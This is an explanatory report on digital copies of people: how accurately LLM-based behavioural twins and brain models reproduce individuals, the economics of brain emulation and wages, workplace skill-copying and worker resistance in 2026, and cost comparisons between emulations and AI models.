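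The third distortion is that the copies were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. The fourth is a set of ideological leanings. For example, the copies' answers showed more trust in people, and more acceptance of employers who use algorithms to choose staff, than their originals' answers did.

The fifth is hyper-rationality, meaning that the copies were better informed and more logical than the people they copied. They tended to answer factual questions correctly even when the originals did not. They also didn't show some common human biases, unless the experiment was so famous that it was probably in the model's training data. In one case, copies strongly preferred a preselected option in a classic experiment but not in a new one that tested the same bias.

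This was a hard test because the new studies covered topics far from the original questions, but people who want a copy will usually want to use it in new situations.

### Human mistakes are hard to copy

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, looked more closely at the missing biases. They used six language models to build copies from the same group's earlier answers, and tested the copies on 17 tasks. Average accuracy was between 68 and 72 per cent. But when they compared answers to a single question across people, most correlations were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across one person's answers were much higher, as the queuing example suggests.

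The people in the sample had shown 16 biases or similar effects. Depending on the model, the copies reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one experiment, researchers mention a high or low number before asking how many African countries there are, and people's guesses shift towards that number. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93 per cent of the time. In another experiment, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. The copies made with five of the models refused it less than 10 per cent of the time.

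Someone who wants good advice might prefer a copy without the original person's biases. But a firm that wants to know how customers will react to a price needs the copies to have those biases, and so does anyone who claims to have copied a particular person.

People also change as events unfold. Zhang and Ma built copies from surveys taken during the COVID-19 pandemic and gave the copies the date or a description of events at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely improved their predictions.

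### Household records and Facebook posts

Results are more encouraging when the new questions resemble the old ones. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They gave three fairly small language models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people, then asked the models 183 held-out questions from the same survey.

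The best accuracy was 79 per cent. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the correlation from the 19 new studies. One model scored about 65 per cent with no personal information and 76 per cent with all of it. That gain of about 11 points is far larger than the 1.4 points Peng and colleagues found.

Part of the reason is probably that only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while many more were about work, housing or migration. If somebody has described their job and household in detail, a model can often work out other facts about their circumstances. This would help a company fill gaps in its customer records, but it is weaker evidence that the model can imitate how someone thinks.

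Ordinary messages seem less informative. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically under 1,000 words each, and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, was 0.50. Two much smaller models did slightly better, at 0.47, without seeing any posts.

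The error also varied widely between people. GPT-4's error was 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness, but about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 for openness, so a model could keep its average error low by describing almost everyone as open-minded. Giving the models more text didn't reliably reduce their error.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three models were small even by the standards of the time, so these results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The method is still worth copying, because Di Cursi and colleagues tested each model with and without the personal text and checked its errors for unusual people as well as average ones. They also gave the models people's actual personality scores in place of their posts. GPT-4 could turn these scores into consistent answers fairly well, especially for extraversion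 and neuroticism, which suggests its main difficulty was working out what somebody was like from their posts.

### Copies trained on brain recordings

Brain recordings might reveal things about a person that words do not. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person if the time is divided evenly. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

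The team will record each participant's brain activity in two ways, at different times. A powerful MRI scanner will track changes in blood flow and oxygen, which show to within about a millimetre where the brain is active. Wearable sensors will pick up the brain's magnetic fields, which show to within about a millisecond when the activity happens.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. The researchers will then train an AI model on the recordings and behaviour, test its predictions on conditions left out of its training and on other laboratories' data, and compare it with simpler models. They promise to share the data and models with researchers everywhere.

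If the project succeeds, the model will predict how a human brain responds to a given sight, sound or task. Later versions might help doctors test treatments or identify differences between patients. But the team plans to train one model on many people, so the main product will be a model of human brains in general. It might reproduce some differences between participants' brain activity. It would not contain a map of anybody's synapses, and the published plan does not include recovering a participant's memories or modeling how the brain changes as it learns.

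The Transmitter reports that it is still unclear whether the project is feasible or scientifically useful. The greatest uncertainty is whether the institute's "super-resolution" hypothesis is correct. The researchers expect that a model that has to match both kinds of recording and the participants' behaviour will also reveal finer detail than either machine can measure. They hope this detail will rival what scientists get from recordings inside the brain.

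Work on mice offers some support. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes how Andreas Tolias's laboratory at Stanford recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching action films, then trained a model on the recordings. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the model of one mouse could predict the positions and types of thousands of neurons and the connections between them. The researchers checked these predictions against electron microscope images of the same mouse's brain.

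This shows that a model trained on activity can reveal structure that the recordings don't show directly. But Tolias's team recorded individual neurons, whereas the MRI scanner will measure the combined effect on blood flow of tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre. The total is ten spikes whether two neurons send five each or one sends all ten. Precise timing and behaviour will rule out some of the possibilities, but they seem unlikely to leave only one.

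Other researchers have built simpler models of people's brains from resting MRI scans of 6,986 people. Each model has 90 connected regions, and the researchers adjusted its settings until its signals resembled the person's. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports that, for 2,018 people, personal models fitted the recordings 12 per cent better on average than models of the person's group. This is the right comparison because it shows what personal data adds to a model of a typical brain. However, some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers had tuned each personal model to that person.

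The Warwick review of digital twin brains predicts that future models will combine microscope maps of small pieces of tissue, statistical estimates of the wiring over larger areas, and MRI scans of the individual (The Brighter Side of News, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). Since nobody can take microscope images throughout a living brain, most of the fine wiring in such a model would have to be based on other people's brains. Brain copies would then have the same problem as copies made from words, because they would rely on what is typical of people wherever researchers couldn't measure the individual.

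### Will more data and better models close the gap?

In two studies, newer AI models seem to have made little or no difference to the accuracy of behavioural copies, although optimists expect errors to shrink as developers collect more data and use better models. Park and colleagues repeated their 2024 analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model from the AI company Anthropic, using the same 1,052 people. The copies based on interviews matched 69.4 per cent of survey answers, compared with 68.9 per cent before two years of rapid progress in AI, though the two analyses may not have scored exactly the same questions. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than the older GPT-4.1.

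More of the same data doesn't help much either. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that adding personal answers greatly improved the correlation at first, but the last quarter added almost nothing.

Adding a different kind of data is more useful. Copies that had both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions matched about three percentage points more of the person's answers than copies that had only one of these sources. In a sample of 200 people, these fuller copies agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for copies based on demographic facts and 80 per cent for people agreeing with themselves. The fuller copies thus closed 12 of the 19 points between the demographic copies and the person's own consistency. They were also closer to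 their originals than to the model's default answers, which reverses the first of the five distortions.

Prompting a model with both interviews and survey answers reduced a set of eight distortions by about half, compared with copies based on demographic facts. Fine-tuning a smaller model on people's answers reduced them by about 69 per cent.

These improvements did not extend to the economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues measured errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the fuller copies did no better, at 0.29. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The fine-tuned model reached 0.24, but by giving almost everyone the same answer.

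Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, another two hours of conversation wouldn't help much, but records of real choices might. Nobody has yet shown how much such records would improve a copy.

Copies built from rich data already come fairly close to matching people's survey answers as well as people repeat their own. Sceptics who argue that behaviour contains too little information about the mind behind it are therefore too pessimistic about predicting survey answers, but their argument is much stronger as a claim about minds. Zhang and Ma point out that two systems can give similar answers for different reasons. They asked language models for their first word associations with various prompts and compared these with people's. Fewer than half of the words in the two sets were the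 same.

The small size of the records also supports the sceptics. A transcript of 6,500 words takes up roughly 300,000 bits as plain text, a tiny fraction of the lifetime's recording that Sandberg and Bostrom compared with a brain's wiring. Very different brains could have produced the same interview, and the language model can give the right answers without working like any of them.

A good behavioural copy is therefore a realistic goal for familiar kinds of questions, but better scores on those questions don't bring the copy much closer to being an emulation. They may not even make it convincing to people who know the original. Most of these tests used questions with a fixed set of answers, and none included Brunet's test of six months with a husband or wife.

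## Who would pay for copies of people, and does competition force the pace?

A copy of a person could be worth paying for even if it wouldn't convince their spouse. A good contract lawyer may have spent twenty years learning to spot clauses that will cause trouble, and when she retires, her firm has to train someone else from the beginning. If the firm could copy her skill, it would pay for those twenty years once, and each further copy would cost only what it takes to run, as is already the case with the software companies sell.

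The economist Robin Hanson worked out where this might lead in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) and later expanded on it in his book *The Age of Em*. He writes about emulations of particular people, which he calls uploads or "ems", but much of his reasoning applies to any copy that can do a person's job.

### How copying could push wages down

Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to emulate a brain before they can write software as capable as one. Human work would then still be scarce and valuable, so anyone who could create more workers could make money. He expects some people to volunteer for scanning even if it destroys their brains, and investors to pay for the scans.

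His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills and memories but not her job, her belongings or her spouse. She may well agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start out owing the price of its own computer.

The same reasoning applies to the third copy and the thousandth. Each one adds a lawyer to the market and lowers the wage slightly, until the wage reaches the least that she would accept. Even if most uploads refused to be copied, wages would still fall, because a few willing ones could fill the whole market unless they agreed to keep their pay up. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

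Hanson also expects the minimum to fall. Investors would prefer to lend to capable people who are content with little, since they are the most likely to repay. Copies of those people would multiply fastest. Pay could eventually approach the cost of keeping an upload running.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson gave a rule for the wage that would result in any job once manufacturers could make the computers quickly. In symbols:

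*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *m*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, and *n* is the number of trained copies that share this cost. *m* is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

Suppose a human lawyer earns $150,000 a year. Hardware for one copy costs $10,000 a year, training costs $100,000 a year when spread over a working life, and the extra payoff is $2,000.

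| Copies sharing the training | Hardware | Training per copy | Extra payoff | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $112,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $100 | $2,000 | $12,100 |

With a thousand copies, the wage is about 8 per cent of the human lawyer's, and nearly all of it pays for hardware.

These invented figures assume that the copies work as well as the original, that clients accept them, that the law allows unlimited copying, and that at least two groups of copies compete. Hanson notes that a single family of copies could limit its numbers and charge well above its running costs, as software companies do, and clients would then get much less of the saving.

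The result depends most on the price of hardware. A human brain emulation would need thousands of chips. If it needed 5,000, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, it would cost $10,000 an hour, or about $88 million a year, which is far too much for work such as reading contracts. The price would have to halve 13 times to reach the $10,000 a year in the table, which would take 26 years at one halving every two years. A skill copy runs on an ordinary AI model, so *h* is already low, and the main uncertainty is whether the copy is good enough.

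Hanson expects total wealth to grow even if wages fall, so people who owned shares or land, or had lent money to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. People who had only their work to sell would lose out. He therefore advises people to diversify their savings in advance, and thinks governments would do better to tax copies and compensate the losers than to ban copying.

Economists disagree about whether wages would fall across the whole economy. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first do only the few jobs that suit them best. This makes human workers more productive and raises their wages, but wages can fall once machines take over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that new technology might hold wages up for a while, but that in the long run shortages of land and energy would probably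 push them below what people need to live on. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that in the simplest models wages rise even when machines can do everything people can, because people still gain by trading with machines that are relatively better at other things. It also accepts that wages could fall to zero.

Hanson's conclusion is better supported for a single trade. Whatever happens to the average wage, a contract lawyer can't expect to keep her current fees if thousands of equally good lawyers offer the same work for $12,100 a year.

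### What firms did in 2026

Some employers have begun to try a modest form of copying people by preserving their staff's working knowledge. The best-known tool is colleague.skill, which Zhou and colleagues built to preserve what a departing teammate knows. Hou (2026), in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, reports that its creator, 24-year-old researcher Zhou Tianyi, wrote the first version in four hours. It appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, on 30 March 2026.

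Nearly 15,000 GitHub users starred, or bookmarked, the project within days, according to Caixin's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026). Zhou and colleagues report a total of about 18,500 by 28 May, so roughly four fifths of the stars came during the initial publicity. Starring a project takes little effort and doesn't show that anyone has used the tool at work.

Much of the project's spread came from people playing with it. They made skills that imitated their bosses, former partners and doctoral supervisors, as well as Warren Buffett and Steve Jobs, and joked about a "universe of skills". Others talked of "refining" their colleagues, which made Zhou uncomfortable, according to Caixin. The project's gallery of 215 skills is also small compared with ClawHub, a registry for an AI agent called OpenClaw. ClawHub had more than 13,700 skills in June, most of which presumably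 describe tasks rather than people.

There is better evidence for a case at a gaming media company in Shandong province. Hou describes how staff there found themselves talking to a "digital avatar" of a man who had resigned. An anonymous source at the company said the man had agreed to it. The avatar answers routine questions, fills in spreadsheets, prepares slides and sends calendar invitations. The source admitted it was not as smart as the man. The Jerusalem Post describes what appears to be the same replica, and quotes an employee who found it "a bit clumsy". An ordinary AI assistant can do most of these tasks, so it isn't clear what the man's records added.

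Industry insiders told Hou that some companies rank workers by how many AI skills they have and that some routinely require staff to hand over skills, but the article doesn't name any of the companies. Caixin's accounts are more specific. A software engineer at a cloud provider in Seattle said that the team's experience had gone into skills for reviewing code. A Stanford student took an internship writing animation scripts for a Chinese technology company and found that her real task was to teach an AI system to write with a human feel, which was often slower than writing the scripts herself. These people know their own workplaces, but a few accounts can't show how common the practice is.

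Meta's programme is the best documented because the company confirmed it. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quoted internal memos about a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. The tool would record US-based employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. Other accounts that week, including Roytburg (2026) in Fortune, drew on the same report.

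According to one memo, Meta's models struggled with things people do easily, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. In another memo, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta was about to lay off 10 per cent of its staff, so many employees suspected they were training their replacements.

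In June, after more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the programme's recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. On 22 June the company halted the programme because anyone at Meta could read sensitive data about its staff, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that it was still suspended in mid-September. By then the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and Meta had said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned.

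A model trained on thousands of people's clicks learns mostly what they have in common, such as how to find a file or fill in a form, so Meta was not copying individual employees. Such a model can still replace work, and it makes the employer less dependent on any one person's cooperation.

### Workers who hide what they know

Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, opposed Zhou's tool because she objected to a company turning people into files that go on working for it without pay. Within days she had released an "anti-distillation" tool for workers whose employers ask them to write down their skills. The worker enters an honest document, and the tool produces a version that looks professional but leaves out the valuable parts.

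Hou's newspaper, China Daily, tested the tool on advice about feature writing. The original advice was to open by placing a character in a specific scene, where a decision or a few words of dialogue would reveal the wider theme. The tool changed this to say that the opening "can take different forms" depending on the effect the writer wants. Caixin reports that the tool attracted more than 4 million views. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide which of their abilities are hardest to replace, so that they can share the standard procedures and keep the rest to themselves.

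These tools only protect documents that the worker hasn't yet handed over. If the employer already holds years of emails and chats, it can make its own skill copy from those. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPersona*, propose a defence for this situation, in which the worker can't change old records but can add new ones. Their program works in four steps:

1. It reads the worker's past messages and decides which of two opposite descriptions fits them better on each of 16 traits, such as orderliness, assertiveness and preciseness.
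2. It reverses all 16, so an orderly, blunt person becomes a disorderly, tactful one.
3. It groups reversed traits that a single message could express naturally, using a table in which a language model has scored 480 possible pairs from 0 to 5.
4. It writes a small number of believable messages that show these traits, and the worker adds them to the archive.

Anyone who later distils the whole archive will probably get a misleading picture of the person. Wang and colleagues report that the method works with several AI models and distillation tools. But the 16 traits concern personality and style, and a company that wants an engineer's code-review checklist may not care whether the copy is tactful. The company could also ignore recent messages.

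Workers could still reduce the value of skill copies by resisting, because those who know the most have the most knowledge to withhold. If a company rewards staff for the number of skills they submit, it may collect many documents that contain little useful knowledge.

### Who owns recorded know-how?

Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, explain why existing law doesn't make clear who owns a copy of a worker's skills. Data protection law covers the collection and processing of personal data, and intellectual property law covers works that somebody has created. A worker's judgement, built up over many years, doesn't fit well into either category, and often nobody can say how much of it came from the employer's training. Even if ownership were clear, someone would have to decide who may keep using the copy and who gets the profits. Qian and Yu also ask who is to blame when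 a copy that speaks like a former employee makes mistakes and that person can't correct it.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, would let companies own data about the work but not the wider abilities a person develops through experience. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, since copying a skill turns data about the work into something like those abilities. Chen Tianhao, of Tsinghua University, thinks employers and employees should settle the question in their contracts for now. That would help star employees more than people who have to accept whatever contract they are offered.

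Chinese workers have some protection. A lawyer quoted by Caixin says that using employees' data to train AI goes beyond normal personnel management and needs their explicit permission. A court in Hangzhou ruled against an employer that had used AI to justify a 40 per cent pay cut and a dismissal. It awarded 261,000 yuan (about $38,300). But the ruling concerned the terms of employment, so it doesn't settle who owns a worker's know-how.

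Enforcing such rights is difficult. Caixin reports that Li Yao, a video editor, discovered after resigning that her former employer was using an AI clone of her voice in advertisements. She now spends her evenings looking for more of these ads, but new ones replace those she gets removed. Li can recognize her own voice, but a worker whose emails helped to train an office agent may never find out, and would struggle to prove it in court.

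Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that no federal law in the United States limits the surveillance of workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it. Valerio De Stefano, also a law professor, said European law would probably forbid what Meta was doing. Companies may therefore collect this kind of data wherever the rules are loosest, though data recorded in one country could affect jobs in every country.

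### Selling experts and bringing back the dead

Other customers want a copy of one particular person. Delphi, an American company, builds chatbots of coaches, authors and other experts from material such as their books and talks, and the experts can charge the public to use the chatbots. Unlike in the workplace cases, the person copied agrees to it and shares in the income.

Even a mediocre replica can be profitable. A consultant who sells 1,000 hours a year at $300 an hour earns $300,000 and has no more time to sell. A replica with 1,250 subscribers at $20 a month would bring in the same amount each year, before costs. Each subscriber would get something much worse than an hour with the consultant, but a month's subscription would cost less than a tenth as much. They would be paying partly for the consultant's name, which a rival chatbot can't legally offer.

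People have also made replicas of experts without permission. Soon after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions, somebody put a "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" on GitHub. Its creator said that it drew on Zhang's books, interviews and other public material and could answer questions in his voice. Qian and Yu recount that people were soon arguing about whether this was a memorial or a new way of taking something from him.

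Relatives want copies of the dead for comfort. After his father died suddenly in 2021, Colin, a student at Peking University, built an AI version of him from the messages and voice recordings he had left. Colin told Hou that he cried as he gave it the family's news, and that it helped him and his mother with their grief.

Companies in China sell similar replicas, a trade that MIT Technology Review's *China has a flourishing market for deepfakes that clone the dead* described in 2024. It also mentions a replica of a 12-year-old, made so that people could keep talking to the child "anytime, anywhere". Reliable sales figures are scarce, so it is hard to check whether the market is flourishing, and customers may stop using the service after a few weeks of mourning. Demand could still persist as general AI improves, though, because mourners want to talk to the particular person they lost.

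### Does competition make copying inevitable?

Suppose two law firms each make $10 million a year, and copying their best lawyers' skills would cost each firm $2 million. If only one firm does it, that firm takes $4 million of profit from the other. If both do it, neither gains an advantage and each has spent $2 million.

| First firm's yearly profit | Rival doesn't copy | Rival copies |
|---|---|---|
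| First firm copies | $12 million | $8 million |
| First firm doesn't copy | $10 million | $6 million |

Each firm does better by copying people, whether or not its rival does. So both copy and make $8 million each, although each would have made $10 million if neither had. People who call copying inevitable usually have something like this in mind.

If copying alone brought in only $1 million, the firm would make $9 million by copying and $10 million by not copying. It would also do better not to copy if its rival did. So competition spreads copying only if copies are worth more than they cost and neither an agreement between the firms nor a law stops them both from copying. The next section considers whether ordinary AI offers the same advantage for less, in which case competition will spread AI instead.

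Skill copies could plausibly give companies an advantage, but nobody has measured it well. Zhou and colleagues describe how their tool works but do not study whether teams that use it do better. Hou's source thought the Shandong avatar was worse than the man it replaced. Companies may still imitate one another out of fear of falling behind, but that trend can fade if the results disappoint.

Meta's experience suggests that firms can hold back. Protests and a security failure stopped its staff-recording programme for at least twelve weeks, even though it is in one of the most competitive industries in the world. Meta could presumably get training data in other ways, so the pause may have done it little harm. That also counts against inevitability, because a company with other options doesn't need to record its staff.

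The argument that competition forces the pace is weaker still for replicas of experts and the dead. A consultant may feel some pressure if other consultants sell replicas, but clients who want her advice can't get it from a replica of someone else. A family that chooses not to recreate a dead parent loses nothing to families that do.

Emulation would bring by far the largest advantage if it worked as Hanson describes. He suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs, so being early could be worth a fortune. He also argues that a ban would only delay emulation, because unless all the major countries agreed to it, someone would develop uploads in a country without one. Computers would improve during the delay, which he thinks would make the eventual change more sudden and unequal.

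This argument is persuasive about copying an existing upload, since a file is easy to hide and move across borders, but less persuasive about making the first one. A project with 19,000 electron microscopes, or a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars, would be hard to hide, and a government could easily refuse to fund it. Hanson's competitors also appear only when success is close enough for investors to expect a return. He calls the day this investment begins the "dawn", and somebody has to pay for the decades of work before it.

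### The money behind emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people now work directly on brain emulation, less than a third of the number who signed the petition at Meta. At a generous $200,000 each, 500 people would cost $100 million a year. Imaging one human brain with electron microscopes could cost almost 5,000 times as much, judging by the Wellcome Trust's budget for a mouse brain.

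The delay explains a lot of this. Zhou had a working skill copy after four hours, and a company that tries one can tell within weeks whether it saves time. An investor in human emulation might wait 40 years. To earn 10 per cent a year, each dollar invested today would have to grow to about $45 by then. If the chance of success were one in ten, a successful project would have to return about $450 for every dollar invested. It would also have to protect that profit from competitors, who could use the published science without having paid for it.

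Eon Systems and a few other companies have accepted the risk, but charities, governments and philanthropists pay for much of the brain mapping that emulation would need. Most of them want to understand brains or treat disease. Their money has made scanning far cheaper per neuron, and could keep doing so even if nobody wanted an upload. Few of them have a reason to pay for the last steps, which only emulation requires. Commercial competition could greatly speed up those steps, but only after others had paid for most of the research and made success look likely.

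## Would ordinary AI make copied minds unnecessary?

An employer has no reason to pay for a copy of a lawyer to read contracts if an AI system can read them just as well for less. Hanson's prediction of falling wages depends on emulation arriving before equally capable software. The software now looks likely to arrive first, which would remove most of the commercial demand for emulations.

A writer known as djbinder set out this argument on the online forum LessWrong in 2026, in a memo called *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. It has three main steps:

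1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly all the cognitive work that people do, will probably arrive before anyone can emulate a human brain.
2. An emulation would cost far more to run than a person or an AI system.
3. AI will probably keep improving after it matches people, while an emulation would inherit the limits of a human brain.

In support of the third step, djbinder points out that evolution shaped the brain under severe physical constraints, and that much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful emulation would have to reproduce that activity too, which would make it more expensive.

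AI systems in late 2026 can do a lot of skilled work. In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 84.5 per cent on the company's own 99-question medicinal chemistry test, compared with 58.2 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026)).

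These results don't show that AGI is close, but emulation has much further to go, since nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Emulation could still arrive first if AI stalled for several decades just short of human ability. Some kinds of judgement might then remain beyond AI, and an emulation would reproduce them without anyone having to understand them.

### What an hour of emulation would cost

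In djbinder's central estimate, a human brain emulation needs about 20,000 chips of the H100 class, a type that AI companies use in large numbers. Renting one costs about $2 an hour:

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour

A senior office worker costs about $200 an hour, and an emulation running at human speed would cost 200 times as much, or about $40,000 an hour. It might run up to five times faster than a person for the same hourly cost. At that top speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $8,000, still 40 times the worker's price.

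AI systems are cheaper still. The same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, at 8 to 16 chips each. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). Leading models cost $40 per million output tokens in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so the memo would cost 12 cents. The same memo would cost $120,000 if an emulation took three hours to write it.

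| The emulation compared with | Gap | Halvings of cost needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| A $200-an-hour worker, if it runs at five times human speed | 40 times | 5.3 |
| A $200-an-hour worker, if it runs at human speed | 200 times | 7.6 |
| Copies of an AI model on the same chips | 1,250 to 2,500 times | 10.3 to 11.3 |
| An AI model writing one memo | 1,000,000 times | 20 |

The last row overstates the gap because it leaves out the long working notes that current models often write before they answer. If those notes were 97,000 tokens long, the memo would cost $4 and the gap would shrink to a factor of 30,000. The third row treats one AI copy as equal to one person, which overstates AI's ability on some tasks and greatly understates it on others.

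If the cost of emulation halved every two years, it would match the worker's price in about 11 to 15 years. But cheaper chips would reduce the price of AI just as much, so the last two gaps could narrow only through improvements that helped emulation more than they helped AI.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The figure of 20,000 chips comes from a series of rough estimates, many of which djbinder made with help from Anthropic's Claude. The series starts with a fairly detailed model from Zanichelli and colleagues, which divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second. That takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. One chip can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ calculations of this kind a second, so the model would need about 209,000 chips. Fetching the data for every synapse at every update would raise the number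 to between 400,000 and 1,000,000.

Most of this effort is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. A program can instead wait until a spike reaches a synapse, then calculate how the synapse has changed since the last spike. djbinder estimates that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and storing numbers less precisely would double the speed again.

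After these savings, the limit is memory, because even idle synapses have to be kept there. The full set takes up 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At 80 gigabytes per chip, 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 chips. The central figure of 20,000 chips therefore also depends on leaving out many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed model of a brain. The memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, or $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

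The cost could be much higher or lower depending on how much detail the emulation needs. If each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses needed 100 numbers to describe its chemistry, at two bytes each, the data would fill 425,000 chips, which would cost $850,000 an hour. Simpler neurons would hardly reduce the memory needed, since synapses take up most of it, but they could make the emulation faster. With the detailed neurons, each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its share of the brain, slightly more than the 10 microseconds allowed at ten times human speed. If neurons as simple as those in the fly model were good enough, and the same chips could exchange spikes quickly enough, they might reach 20 times human speed, at which an hour of work would cost $2,000.

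If each chip held four times as much memory, 5,000 would be enough, but each would have four times as many neurons to update, so the emulation would run more slowly.

The most important assumption is how far the emulation can be compressed. Engineers could train a smaller neural network to imitate it, a process called distillation. Carlsmith (2020), cited in the memo, estimated that 10¹⁵ calculations a second might be enough to do what the brain does. At the speed used above, that would take 15 chips and cost $30 an hour, which would close the cost gap with the human worker.

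Nobody knows whether a particular person would survive such compression. djbinder thinks engineers could probably distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at a reasonable cost, but doubts that this would work for the way a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. Training on ten years of an emulation's life, run at five times human speed, would take two years and cost about $700 million. It might also mean putting a conscious being through those ten years just to produce training data. A network trained only to match the emulation's outputs would be a simulation, and would share the weakness of other behavioural copies in unfamiliar situations.

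So one good compression method could reverse the comparison with human wages. The comparison with AI is much less likely to change, because whatever makes a distilled brain cheap would probably make other neural networks cheap too, and their developers wouldn't have to preserve anybody's personality.

### Buyers who want a particular person

Cheap AI doesn't satisfy a customer who wants to live on as an upload or have a dead parent back. djbinder accepts this and concludes that the case for emulation must rest on the need for a specific person, with that person's identity and values, rather than on getting work done.

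Running one emulated person continuously at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million a year. But the owner could save the emulation to ordinary storage and run it for only an hour a week, which would cost about $2 million a year in chip rental. A few very rich people could afford that immediately, if they thought such a life worth having.

Such a market could sustain emulation, but it would be far smaller than the labour market Hanson describes. Many customers might also settle for a behavioural copy, as some bereaved families in China already do.

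Scientists and doctors have a different reason to want brain emulations. Schons argues in Asimov Press that emulations would combine the realism of a living brain with the convenience of a computer model, which researchers can alter at will. Zanichelli and colleagues add that doctors could use them to quickly test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. An AI system skilled at chemistry could suggest a drug, but it would still need data on how real brain circuits respond to it. For these purposes, an emulation of a mouse brain might be enough, or one of a typical human brain that ran for a few seconds. This demand therefore supports emulation research but may not lead to a copy of any particular person.

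### Could AI bring emulation sooner?

AI could also make emulation easier to develop. PATHFINDER already speeds up proofreading, and a system as capable as the best neuroscientists could also design experiments and write simulation software. djbinder assumes that such AI would quickly remove every non-physical obstacle, then asks how long the physical steps would take.

| Step | Time after AGI | What takes the time |
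|---|---|---|
| Working out how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons need 1 to 3 months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches |
| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | At least one brain to scan, emulate and compare with the living animal's behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

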